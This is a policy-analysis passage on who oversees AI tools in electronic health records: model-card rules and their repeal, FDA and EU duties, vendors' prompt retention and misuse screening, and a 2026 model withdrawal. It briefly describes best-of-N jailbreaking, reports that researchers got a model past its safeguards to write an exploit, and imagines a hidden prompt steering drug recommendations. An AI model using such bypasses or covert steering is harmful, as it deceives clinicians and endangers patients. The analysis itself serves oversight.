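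Certification therefore lets the government regulate AI through a few companies. Epic alone supplies more than two-fifths of acute-care hospitals, and when it documents a tool to satisfy the rules, that documentation covers all of those hospitals. The government does not have to inspect each hospital or decide how to regulate OpenAI. Market concentration makes this kind of oversight easier, although it may also harm competition.

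### What HTI-1 required

ONC first used certification to regulate predictive AI in HTI-1, a rule it finalised in December 2023. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft. Vendors had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

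For each predictive tool it supplies, a vendor must give users access to 31 source attributes, facts about how the tool was developed, how it performs and how the vendor maintains it. People often call the full set a model card. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

| Subject | Attributes | What the card for a sepsis score would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | Who developed and paid for the tool, and what the score means |
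| Purpose | 4 | Which patients and staff it is for, and its role in their decisions |
| Warnings | 2 | Known risks, and settings where staff should not use it |
| Development data | 4 | Which patients the data included, and whether race or age was an input |
| Fairness in development | 2 | What the developer did to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, and on which patients |
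| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness, in the developer's data and in other data |
| Monitoring | 4 | How anyone checks accuracy and fairness over time, including locally |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer revises the tool and corrects its faults |

HTI-1 requires vendors to disclose tests but not to carry them out. If nobody has validated a tool outside the developer's own data, the vendor can mark that information as unavailable and still comply.

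If the rule had applied to Epic's first sepsis model, which long predates it, the card would have given Epic's own AUC of up to 0.83. Before the Michigan study, it would probably have stated that no information on external validation was available. A careful committee could have taken that gap as a reason to test the model, as Michigan did, but a less careful one might have seen 0.83 and bought it. Neither committee would necessarily have learned how Epic dated the start of sepsis, because the card did not have to define the outcome in that much detail.

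HTI-1 also requires vendors to analyse the risks of their predictive tools, such as unreliable or unfair results, take steps to reduce those risks, and set policies for the data the tools use. Vendors must publish a summary of these practices, but they need only make the source attributes available to users of the software, so independent researchers gained little from the rule.

### Generative tools and outside products

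HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives ONC's definition of the tools that need a card. The definition covers technology that supports decision-making by using relationships learned from training or example data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A language model can therefore qualify if clinicians use its output to make decisions.

A sepsis score clearly meets this definition and a drafted appointment confirmation clearly does not, but chart summaries are harder to classify. A summary makes a recommendation if it advises a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing. If it lists the last six kidney results, it may only be presenting information, even though a doctor will use it to choose the dose. A vendor therefore has some room to argue that its product only presents information.

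HTI-1's list of attributes also suits generative tools less well, because it was designed mainly for models that predict an outcome. No single accuracy figure describes a summary. If Epic builds a summariser on an OpenAI model, it could describe its own prompt and choice of notes, but it may not know which patients, if any, appeared in the training data.

HTI-1 mostly exempts outside products. Epic must provide a card for any predictive tool it supplies as part of its certified software, even if another company wrote the algorithm. It does not have to provide one for a tool that a hospital buys directly from Ambience, even if doctors open that tool inside Epic. ChatGPT for Healthcare is exempt for the same reason. Certified software must let selected hospital staff record source attributes, so a hospital could fill in a card for an outside tool, but HTI-1 does not require the outside company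 to provide the information.

In the 2025 hospital survey, 85% of hospitals using generative AI got at least some of it from outside companies, so the rule does not cover a large part of this market. Vendors of native features also bear a compliance cost that their rivals avoid. Hospitals can reduce both problems by asking every supplier the same 31 questions.

### What HTI-5 removes

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, reported that ONC significantly scaled back these plans in the final rule, HTI-5. The rule removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. ONC also postponed its proposed changes to the rules on information blocking, as Vaidya (2026) noted in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

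Despite this retreat, the final rule still removes model cards. Vendors will no longer have to show source attributes, keep them up to date or meet the risk-management requirement, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, sets the general effective date at 60 days after publication and delays a few amendments until 1 January 2027. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, gives the general effective date as 28 December 2026. The AI requirements end that day, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They will have applied for three days less than two years.

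In its proposal, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In the final rule, as Nonalgorithmic summarises it, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

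A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. The attributes' original purpose supports this view. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from AHIMA, the association of health information managers, describes them as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Organisations make that judgement before doctors start using the tool and again when the tool changes.

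Low use of the cards at the bedside is a good reason to stop putting them on clinicians' screens, but a weak reason to stop requiring vendors to write them. Suppose ten members of a hospital committee read the card for a sepsis score and none of the hospital's 2,000 clinicians ever opens it. Only about 0.5% of the people who could have read the card did so, but those ten decided whether the clinicians would get the tool. ONC could have moved the information to a page for purchasers or to a public website.

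The commenters also need evidence for their argument, since a committee may file a card without reading it and many small hospitals have no AI committee.

### Who pays for the information

ONC estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year. The proposal would have removed 20 more criteria, yet ONC estimated that it would save slightly less, $1.53 billion. ONC may have changed its assumptions or used a different year's prices. If it did neither, the criteria it kept cost vendors very little, and most of the saving comes from a few provisions. The model card provision could be one of them, because a vendor has to revise a card whenever the tool changes.

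These savings go to software developers. In the proposal, ASTP/ONC expected no new costs apart from about $284,000 for people to read the document. That estimate omits the cost to hospitals that still want the information and will have to ask for it. A vendor can write one card for all its customers, but each hospital has to negotiate its own contract. To use invented figures, if 4,400 hospitals each spent 50 hours a year getting the information, at $100 an hour, the total would be $22 million, or about a fifth of the yearly saving.

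ASTP/ONC also argued that developers would keep most of the functions it planned to stop certifying. It gave the example of the list of a patient's implanted devices, which is already in the software and would be costly to remove. That argument is weaker for model cards. Developers may well keep the screen that displays a card, but if nobody revises the card itself, it will be out of date after a couple of updates to the model.

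Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require new answers with every model update. A large health system choosing between vendors can probably get such a clause. A small hospital halfway through a ten-year contract has much less bargaining power and is also less likely to have tested the tool itself. The EHR Association (2026), which represents electronic health record vendors, welcomed HTI-5 and said several of the changes would help healthcare providers as well as developers.

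### Where the FDA draws the line

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
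4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on these conditions treated software that gives a risk score for a specific disease as a device, which would have included many of the predictive tools in patient records. A January 2026 revision was more permissive. For example, when only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA no longer enforces its device rules on software that recommends that option alone, provided the software meets the other conditions. Urgent alerts still count as devices, because a nurse responding to a sepsis alarm has little time to check the reasoning behind it.

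Practice has not always matched the line between software that needs FDA authorisation and software that does not. By the time the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from Prenosis in 2024, hundreds of hospitals had used Epic's first sepsis score without such authorisation.

A chart summary with links to the source notes probably falls outside FDA regulation, because the doctor can check it. Congress also exempted software that stores and displays patient records, as long as it does not analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. A summariser that only condenses notes is close to that exemption. If it also suggests diagnoses, it has to meet the four conditions for decision support to stay exempt.

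The fourth condition may lead vendors that want to stay outside device regulation to keep publishing some of what was on the model card. The guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how its logic works and how they validated it. But vendors usually decide for themselves that a product is not a device, and the FDA does not routinely check the explanations that come with these products.

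The overlap ONC describes is therefore only partial. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision-support tools in patient records fall outside FDA review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule as a federal minimum for them. That rule requires hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any risk of discrimination. One of HTI-1's source attributes shows whether a tool uses these characteristics. Without the card, a hospital has the same duty but has to get this information from the vendor some other way.

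### Duties along the chain in Europe

The disclosure rules in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, start with the model developer. Since August 2025, a company that places a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it for companies that build products on it. The documentation must cover what the model can and cannot do, how to integrate it, how much text it accepts at once, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

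The Amsterdam hospital OLVG uses Epic's AI scribe. If Epic built the scribe on a new OpenAI model, OpenAI would have to give Epic this documentation. Epic would learn more about its supplier than US law requires OpenAI to disclose, but this duty does not require Epic to pass the documentation on to OLVG. The documentation also does not cover Epic's prompt or how the scribe performs on Dutch patients. Developers of most open-weight models are exempt from this duty because anyone can examine the model itself.

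Under Commission guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties if its additional training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The fine-tuning that a company like Ambience does is almost certainly far below that threshold. Writing a prompt or choosing which notes to include does not count toward it, however much it changes the summary.

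A separate set of duties applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for emergency triage and many AI medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs and supply instructions that state how accurate the system is. A hospital can become the provider if it changes a system's purpose. For example, a hospital that set up a general-purpose assistant to rank emergency patients by urgency would take on most of the duties of a company selling a triage system. The assistant's original provider would have to help by giving the hospital technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

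Hospitals would learn much more under these high-risk duties than they do from the model documentation, but the duties do not apply yet. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Until then, European hospitals have some protection because EU device law treats most software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device.

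| Rule | Who must act | Who gets the information | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 source attributes | Record vendor | Users of its software | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| FDA device rules | Maker of software that counts as a device | The FDA, and users through labelling | In force |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Hospital | The hospital, if it asks the vendor | In force |
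| EU model documentation | Model developer | Companies that build on the model | In force for new models |
| EU high-risk duties | Provider of the AI system | Hospital | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

### Whether disclosure changed any decisions

ONC says the cards had no demonstrated clinical use, but supporters of the cards say purchasing teams relied on them. No published study appears to have compared hospitals' choices with and without the cards, so neither side has strong evidence. The rise in local testing between the 2023 and 2024 hospital surveys cannot be credited to HTI-1, because hospitals answered both surveys before vendors had to comply with it.

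Supporters of the cards compare them to food labels, so research on those labels offers some help. In 2019, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues pooled 60 studies in the *American Journal of Preventive Medicine* and found that labels reduced the calories people consumed by about 7% and led manufacturers to cut trans fat by about 64%. A label can therefore work even if few customers read it, because a company may improve a product to avoid printing a bad number.

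A record vendor might similarly commission an outside test to avoid writing "not available" under external validation. Epic released seismometer, its free testing tool, in 2024, between the final version of HTI-1 and the compliance date. The timing is consistent with the rule having prompted the release, but three years of criticism of Epic's sepsis model could also explain it. The pressure on vendors is probably weaker than on food companies, because any shopper can read a food label, while model cards are available only to customers who already have the software.

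The evidence that independent checks expose faults is stronger. The Michigan study found faults in Epic's sepsis model, and Nonalgorithmic gives another example from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI companies help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the overall approval rate to 84%. A company would have had little reason to volunteer that 58% figure about its own product.

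Hospitals can still use model cards to identify which tools most need such a check. Those that keep the 31 questions in their contracts could show whether this happens by recording each time an answer leads them to test, restrict or reject a tool.

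## Who can monitor, correct or withdraw a model after release

Disclosure helps a hospital decide whether to switch a tool on. Once staff are using it, someone has to notice faults, and someone has to be able to correct or withdraw it. Service terms specify which company may keep and read the text staff send to a model. Past failures are a better guide to who noticed a fault in practice and how long a correction took.

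### Who keeps the prompts

Companies that run models store some prompts and answers for a time so they can search them for misuse, such as attempts to write malicious software. Which company stores and searches this data depends on who sold the model. Customers can get OpenAI's models from OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon Bedrock, the service that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses to rent out models from several developers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable, its most capable line of generally available models, directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

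The terms published by OpenAI, by Microsoft (as of May 2026), in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and in Anthropic's *Covered Models* divide the work as follows:

| Model and seller | Who stores prompts and answers | Who screens for misuse | When a customer can avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, from OpenAI | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | With OpenAI's approval, which it can withdraw for particular models |
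| OpenAI models, from Microsoft | Microsoft, for a sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft | With Microsoft's approval, though automated checks may continue |
| OpenAI models, from Amazon | AWS, for up to 30 days, if a classifier flags the request | AWS | Eligible customers can ask for it |
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | Anthropic, normally for 30 days, for all traffic | Anthropic | Eligible organisations only, for a limited time |
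| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, from Amazon | AWS, for up to 30 days, for all traffic | AWS | Eligible customers only, until 31 December 2026 |

The rules for OpenAI's models on Bedrock do not cover the company's open-weight models. On Google's cloud, stored Claude Fable data stays with Google, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

In these terms, the customer is the account holder, which may not be the hospital. Duke uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud for Scout, its chart search tool. If Microsoft approves a customer like Duke for an exemption from storage, the customer can confirm it by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false". If Epic holds the Microsoft account behind one of its own features, Epic applies for the exemption and can check the setting, and it would also receive Microsoft's warnings about suspected misuse.

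All this screening is designed to detect misuse. A chart summary that leaves out a drug allergy breaks no usage policy, so a misuse classifier is not designed to flag it. Microsoft does not pass prompts or answers to OpenAI, which protects patients' privacy but keeps OpenAI from seeing errors in daily clinical use. If a model on Microsoft's cloud repeatedly missed allergies in long charts, OpenAI would have to find the problem in its own tests or hear about it from Microsoft, Epic or a hospital.

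### Privacy and the detection of misuse

When Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Amazon required Bedrock customers using it to let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep this data for 30 days and might have staff review it. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary".

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the new data-sharing setting went live in the same minute as the model, with no warning to customers' security teams. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between companies and model developers. One Reddit user who worked with health data had a privacy agreement with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would sign one too. AWS has since changed the arrangement, and now stores the data itself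 and does not share it with the developer.

The new terms are easier for a hospital to accept, but they also split up the evidence of an attack. Anthropic began requiring storage because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If the attacker divides 300 variations equally among Anthropic, Amazon and Google, each company has only 100 on file, and none has the full set unless they share what they find. Anthropic's real-time checks would still apply, since they cover all traffic, whether or not anyone stores it.

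Exempting a customer from data storage makes abuse even harder to detect. Microsoft acknowledges that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. OpenAI can end a customer's exemption for a particular model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, but it must first notify the customer in writing. Hospitals with OpenAI's healthcare agreement can keep using patient data while the exemption is withdrawn, once OpenAI has set up their account for it.

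Platform vendors can pass exemptions on to their own customers for certain products built on Claude, on terms Anthropic agrees with each vendor. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, offers some enterprise customers zero storage when they use Claude Fable 5.1 in its coding assistant, Copilot (GitHub, 2026). A hospital that gets Claude through a records vendor would depend on the terms that vendor had negotiated.

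### Requests that go to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 launched with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for danger. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead of Fable 5. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it told users each time.

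Anthropic's own apps use a fallback automatically when a request is flagged, but a company building a product on the API has to set one up. Without it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a technically successful response marked as a refusal, often with no text. If the product's software checks only whether the request succeeded, a doctor expecting a summary could see a blank panel.

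The simplest setup works on Anthropic's API and on one of two versions of Claude on Google's cloud. On Bedrock, the product's maker has to use Anthropic's software development kit or write its own retry code. When a second model answers, the response includes that model's name, but the company that designs the screen decides whether the doctor sees it.

Ordinary medical text could trigger these classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists virology, toxicology and drug design among the affected subjects, and explains that the checks cover files and connected data as well as what the user types. A doctor could ask a routine question about a patient with pesticide poisoning and get the answer from a different model because of a laboratory report in the chart. If a hospital tested the product on 200 charts and only four involved poisoning, it would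 learn little about the model that answers in those cases. To investigate a complaint, the hospital would need a record of which model wrote each answer.

### Updates, retirements and outages

A customer can usually choose a model by name, but a model with the same name may behave differently on different services. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own apps and API on 6 August, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Until the update reached them, Fable could refuse a biology question on one service and answer it on another.

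| Change or fault | Who can reverse or repair it | How customers heard about it |
|---|---|---|
| New safety classifier | Model developer | Anthropic dated the August change on a help page |
| Retirement of a model from a product | Platform vendor | GitHub posted a notice a month ahead |
| Suspension of a customer over suspected misuse | Cloud host | AWS first emails the address on the account |
| Fault in the developer's service | Model developer | GitHub posted on its status page |
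| Update to a third-party tool | The tool's maker | Researchers in the Wisconsin scribe trial got no notice from Abridge |

The hospital cannot undo the change itself in any of these cases. It can switch the feature off or, if the product allows, choose another model. Notice of a data breach is a separate matter, which Anthropic leaves to its contract with each customer.

GitHub announced on 3 September that Copilot would drop four models on 2 October, including Claude Opus 4.7, and suggested a replacement for each. If a health-record vendor gave hospitals the same 29 days, they would struggle to test the replacement. Detecting a rise in missed allergies from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 new summaries, which one clinician would need nearly 23 eight-hour days to read, and the notice period contained only 21 working days.

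Users get no warning of faults. On 16 July, a problem at a model provider caused errors from 17:33 to 22:04 UTC for Copilot users who had chosen Fable 5, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). On average, 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of almost 31%. Pingoru, a site that tracks outages, dates GitHub's first public notice to 21:05, three and a half hours after the errors began.

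Copilot users could avoid the errors by choosing another model from a menu. Clinicians using a built-in chart summary usually have no such menu, so they would have to wait for the vendor to switch models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw it. The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic supplied to a small group of approved partners for defensive security work.

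Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, so customers had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

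Products built on Fable 5 lost access to it within hours. According to LBC, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day, which removed the best available Claude model, but users could still work with the older Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* also describes Fable 5's removal from Microsoft's office assistant.

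A chart summariser that relied only on Fable 5 would have stopped working. Anthropic's automatic rerouting would not have helped, because it responds only to safety refusals. A vendor could have moved the summariser to Opus 4.8 that evening, but clinicians would then have read summaries from a model and prompt that perhaps nobody had tested together.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July, after 19 days, and planned to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. GitHub also restored it in Copilot on 1 July, according to a post that traeai reproduced.

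Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. It took effect without customers having to install anything.

It is less clear that withdrawing the model prevented any harm. Anthropic checked the technique's results against other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including Haiku 4.5, which stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but it named the models, so other researchers can repeat the test.

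Amazon sells Fable 5, invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Its researchers also found the weakness that led to the model's withdrawal. Having several companies in the distribution chain can therefore add scrutiny, at least when one of them has skilled security researchers.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, as Griot and colleagues arranged with Qwen3-235B, could probably have kept using it under a similar order, because no supplier can switch it off remotely. But the developer also cannot repair the model remotely, so if researchers found a dangerous fault, every hospital with a copy would have to install the correction itself.

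### Faults in the platform

Two older cases show what can happen when health record software is at fault. Neither involved a language model, but an AI feature inside a health record depends on the same kind of alerts, settings and data connections.

Practice Fusion supplied internet-based record software to American medical practices. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, and admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for an alert designed to increase prescriptions. The Justice Department said Practice Fusion had asked the drug company for nearly $1 million. It also alleged that drug companies had helped to choose the guidelines behind Practice Fusion's alerts, set the criteria for when they appeared and, in some cases, written the text. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that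 included paying Practice Fusion.

Practice Fusion's pain alert ran from July 2016 until the spring of 2019, and Bloomberg News reported that it appeared about 230 million times. It looked to doctors like any other clinical reminder. The company could see who had designed the alert and could have removed it from every practice at once, but it was being paid to keep it there. A model card has a field for who funded a tool, but the vendor fills it in. Uncovering the arrangement took federal prosecutors, who could demand contracts and emails.

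A language model could make this kind of influence harder to find. Practice Fusion's alert had fixed criteria and wording, which an investigator could read. A vendor could instead use one sentence in a hidden prompt to ask the model to mention a particular drug where appropriate. The wording would then vary by patient, and a reviewer might need to read hundreds of summaries to notice the pattern.

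In the second case, the vendor had no such motive. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) started using its new record system at the hospital in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. When a doctor ordered a scan, a blood test or a specialist appointment and the software could not match the order to a destination, it sent the order to a holding area called the unknown queue without alerting the doctor. VA's inspector general reported in July 2022 that more than 11,000 orders had gone there by June 2021.

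VA's own reviewers linked the queue to about 150 cases of harm. In one of the most serious, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went to the queue, and nobody booked the appointment. The patient, intending to die, later called a crisis line and was hospitalized.

The inspector general found that Cerner, the vendor, knew about the queue but had not told the hospital's staff. Once staff knew where to look, they could find the missing orders and send them on, but they still depended on Cerner to change how the software handled orders it could not match. VA also had an inspector general with the legal power to demand records and publish its findings, whereas a private hospital with the same fault would have had to negotiate with its vendor.

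The unknown queue is much like a summary that leaves out an allergy, because in both cases the doctor sees nothing wrong. An AI assistant that places orders could combine the two problems if it wrote a sensible order and reported it as sent, while the record system put the order somewhere no one looks.

### One fault, many customers

A vendor that controls a tool centrally can correct it everywhere at once, but its mistakes also reach everyone. Suppose 100 hospitals each run a different summariser, and each summariser has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in any month. On average, one hospital gets a new fault each month. If all 100 use the same summariser, also with a 1% chance, the average is the same, but in 99 months out of 100 no hospital gets a new fault, and in the other month all 100 do.

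The time it takes to find a fault can matter more than how many hospitals have it. If 100 hospitals use separate tools, each with a 1% chance of a new fault every month, and a hospital working alone might take 60 days to notice, each month's new faults cause an average of 60 days of faulty operation across all the hospitals. If the hospitals share one tool with the same 1% chance, a vendor that collects reports from all of them might find and fix a fault in three days, which lowers the average to three days (1% × 100 × 3). But if the vendor hides the fault for 1,000 days, about as long as Practice Fusion's alert ran, the average rises to 1,000 days.

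These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. The case for central control assumes that the vendor looks for faults and admits them. Anthropic corrected Fable 5 in under three weeks, but it was under heavy government pressure and its best product was off the market. A vendor has much less reason to hurry when only a few hospitals have noticed an error.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage a fault can do. If a vendor sends a new prompt to five hospitals for two weeks before the other 95, those five have a chance to catch an obvious fault first. VA's rollout worked partly in this way. The unknown queue appeared at its first hospital, but VA opened four more sites before it stopped the rollout. Staged releases are poor at catching rare errors, because five hospitals may not see enough patients in two weeks for those errors to show up.

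Buying from two vendors gives a hospital less protection than it appears to if both use the same model. Epic and Ambience, for example, have both used OpenAI's models. A weakness in a shared model could lead both products to miss the same allergy, and an outage at OpenAI could stop both if neither had a backup. A hospital that wants to reduce these risks needs a second product that runs on another developer's model.

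Platforms also give organisations controls they would find hard to build themselves. GitHub kept Fable 5 off in Copilot until an administrator enabled it. AWS's *Data retention* explains that a company can set its Bedrock account to zero retention, and AWS will then block any model that requires storage. Epic's account permissions limit which charts ChatGPT can open. These controls work only if administrators know about them. Farris complained that AWS let customers block data sharing across a whole organisation but mentioned this only in a subsection of its documentation.

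Technical controls don't determine who is responsible when a model's summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy. Epic can check its prompt and which notes it sent to the model. Microsoft may have kept no record of the request because it didn't look like misuse, and OpenAI never received the request.

A hospital could reduce this problem by requiring its record vendor to take every error report and pursue it with the other suppliers. The vendor would also have to save the model version, prompt version and list of source notes with each summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS normally delete what they have stored within about 30 days, but a doctor may not discover that a summary left out an allergy until the patient's next visit.

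## Data-access rules and what they leave under the platform's control

A hospital that dislikes its record vendor's chart summaries can connect another company's tool to the same charts, and US law limits how far the vendor can obstruct this. The law helps most when the tool only needs to read the charts. Whether a tool can also write in the chart, appear on the doctor's screen or react when a patient gets worse still depends largely on what the vendor chooses to offer.

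### The ban on information blocking

Congress banned information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the ban took effect in April 2021. The law firm Covington describes information blocking as a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless an exception applies. The ban covers three groups.

| Who | What the government must show | Penalty |
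|---|---|---|
| Developers of certified record software, such as Epic | They knew, or should have known, that the practice was likely to interfere | Up to $1 million per violation, and possible loss of certification |
| Networks that exchange health records | The same | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Hospitals, doctors and other providers | They knew the practice was unreasonable and likely to interfere | Lower Medicare payments |

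A company that only supplies AI usually falls outside all three groups, so it does not need a lawful reason to refuse data to Epic. Epic does need one to refuse data to the company.

The regulations contain ten exceptions. Some protect patients, for instance by letting a hospital withhold information that could put someone in danger. Four others largely determine the terms an outside AI company can get:

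- Under the manner exception, the two sides can agree on any method and price. If they cannot agree, the vendor can offer another method, starting with its certified interface.
- The infeasibility exception lets a vendor refuse a request it cannot reasonably meet, and lists situations that count.
- The fees exception allows charges that cover costs and a reasonable profit, but the vendor cannot base them on whether the customer competes with it.
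- The security exception allows restrictions that address a specific risk and treat everyone alike.

A vendor can use several of these in turn. Suppose an AI company wants a live feed of nursing notes and rejects the vendor's price. The vendor offers its certified interface, which omits some of those notes, and then a nightly export. If the vendor doesn't give the live feed to many similar companies, it can refuse the original request as infeasible. The vendor has probably complied with the law, even though its own summariser can read each note as soon as a nurse signs it.

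### Enforcement since 2021

The federal government received more than a thousand complaints in the first few years, most about healthcare providers. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could not fine developers and networks until September 2023, and penalties for providers followed in mid-2024. In February 2026, nearly five years after the ban took effect, Holland & Knight's *The Wait Is Over* (2026) still described HHS as moving from policy to enforcement.

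A $1 million fine is small for Epic, which has billions in yearly revenue, though the government can fine a company for each violation. Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability* lists loss of certification among the possible consequences for developers. That would be far more serious, but it would also hurt the vendor's customers, whose Medicare income depends on certified software, so the government would find the threat hard to carry out against a company as large as Epic.

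Fewer health information exchanges, which pass records between hospitals and clinics, now report information blocking. In a 2019 survey by Jordan Everson and colleagues, just over half of the country's exchanges reported that record vendors blocked information at least sometimes. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports a more recent ONC finding that fewer companies may be impeding the flow of data, although some could be doing so frequently. An exchange is likely to notice when a hospital's records stop arriving, but it would be less likely to hear about an AI start-up that asked for write access and didn't get it.

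Congress gave companies no right to sue under the Cures Act, but Real Time Medical Systems relied on the Act in a state-law suit against PointClickCare. Real Time analyses nursing-home records to identify residents whose health is getting worse. It collected the records with automated programs that signed in to software from PointClickCare, which also sells analytics. PointClickCare began showing those accounts CAPTCHAs, including some that nobody could solve. Real Time sued for unfair competition under Maryland law, arguing that the CAPTCHAs amounted to information blocking. A federal judge ordered PointClickCare to stop using the unsolvable ones, and an appeals court upheld the order in March 2025.

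PointClickCare argued that the automated traffic threatened its system's security and performance, but the courts found that it had probably not met the conditions for those exceptions. The order was preliminary and did not settle the case, but it is a useful precedent for AI companies because the court treated software that reads records automatically as something a vendor needs a good reason to block.

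### What a FHIR connection provides

Once a hospital has approved an outside tool and switched on the connection, a request for data through FHIR works roughly as follows:

1. The doctor opens the tool and signs in with a hospital account. The tool asks for particular permissions, such as reading medications and allergies.
2. The hospital's server issues an access token, a temporary digital key. The key works only for those permissions and for charts the doctor may open.
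3. The tool asks for one kind of information at a time, for example the patient's allergies. The server returns each allergy as a structured entry, with separate fields for the substance and the reaction.
4. The tool passes some or all of these entries to the model and displays its answer.

If a nurse recorded a penicillin allergy in the allergy list, the tool gets it in the third step. If the allergy appears only in an old letter, the tool also has to request the patient's documents, find the letter and have the model read it. The hospital may hold that letter as a scanned image that its FHIR server does not share, and then the model cannot find the allergy.

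Certification guarantees only part of what a competing product might need.

| What the tool needs | What certified software must provide | What the vendor can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | A standard set, including medications, allergies, laboratory results and common types of note | Whether other data come through a live connection |
| Write access | No general right to change the record | Which outside tools can file notes or prepare orders |
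| A place on the screen | A way to open the tool from inside the record | Where a hospital can put the button, and whether results can appear without a click |
| Notice of events | Answers when the tool asks | Whether to notify the tool when something happens |
| An affordable price | The standard interface, with limits on fees | The price of extra services and connections |
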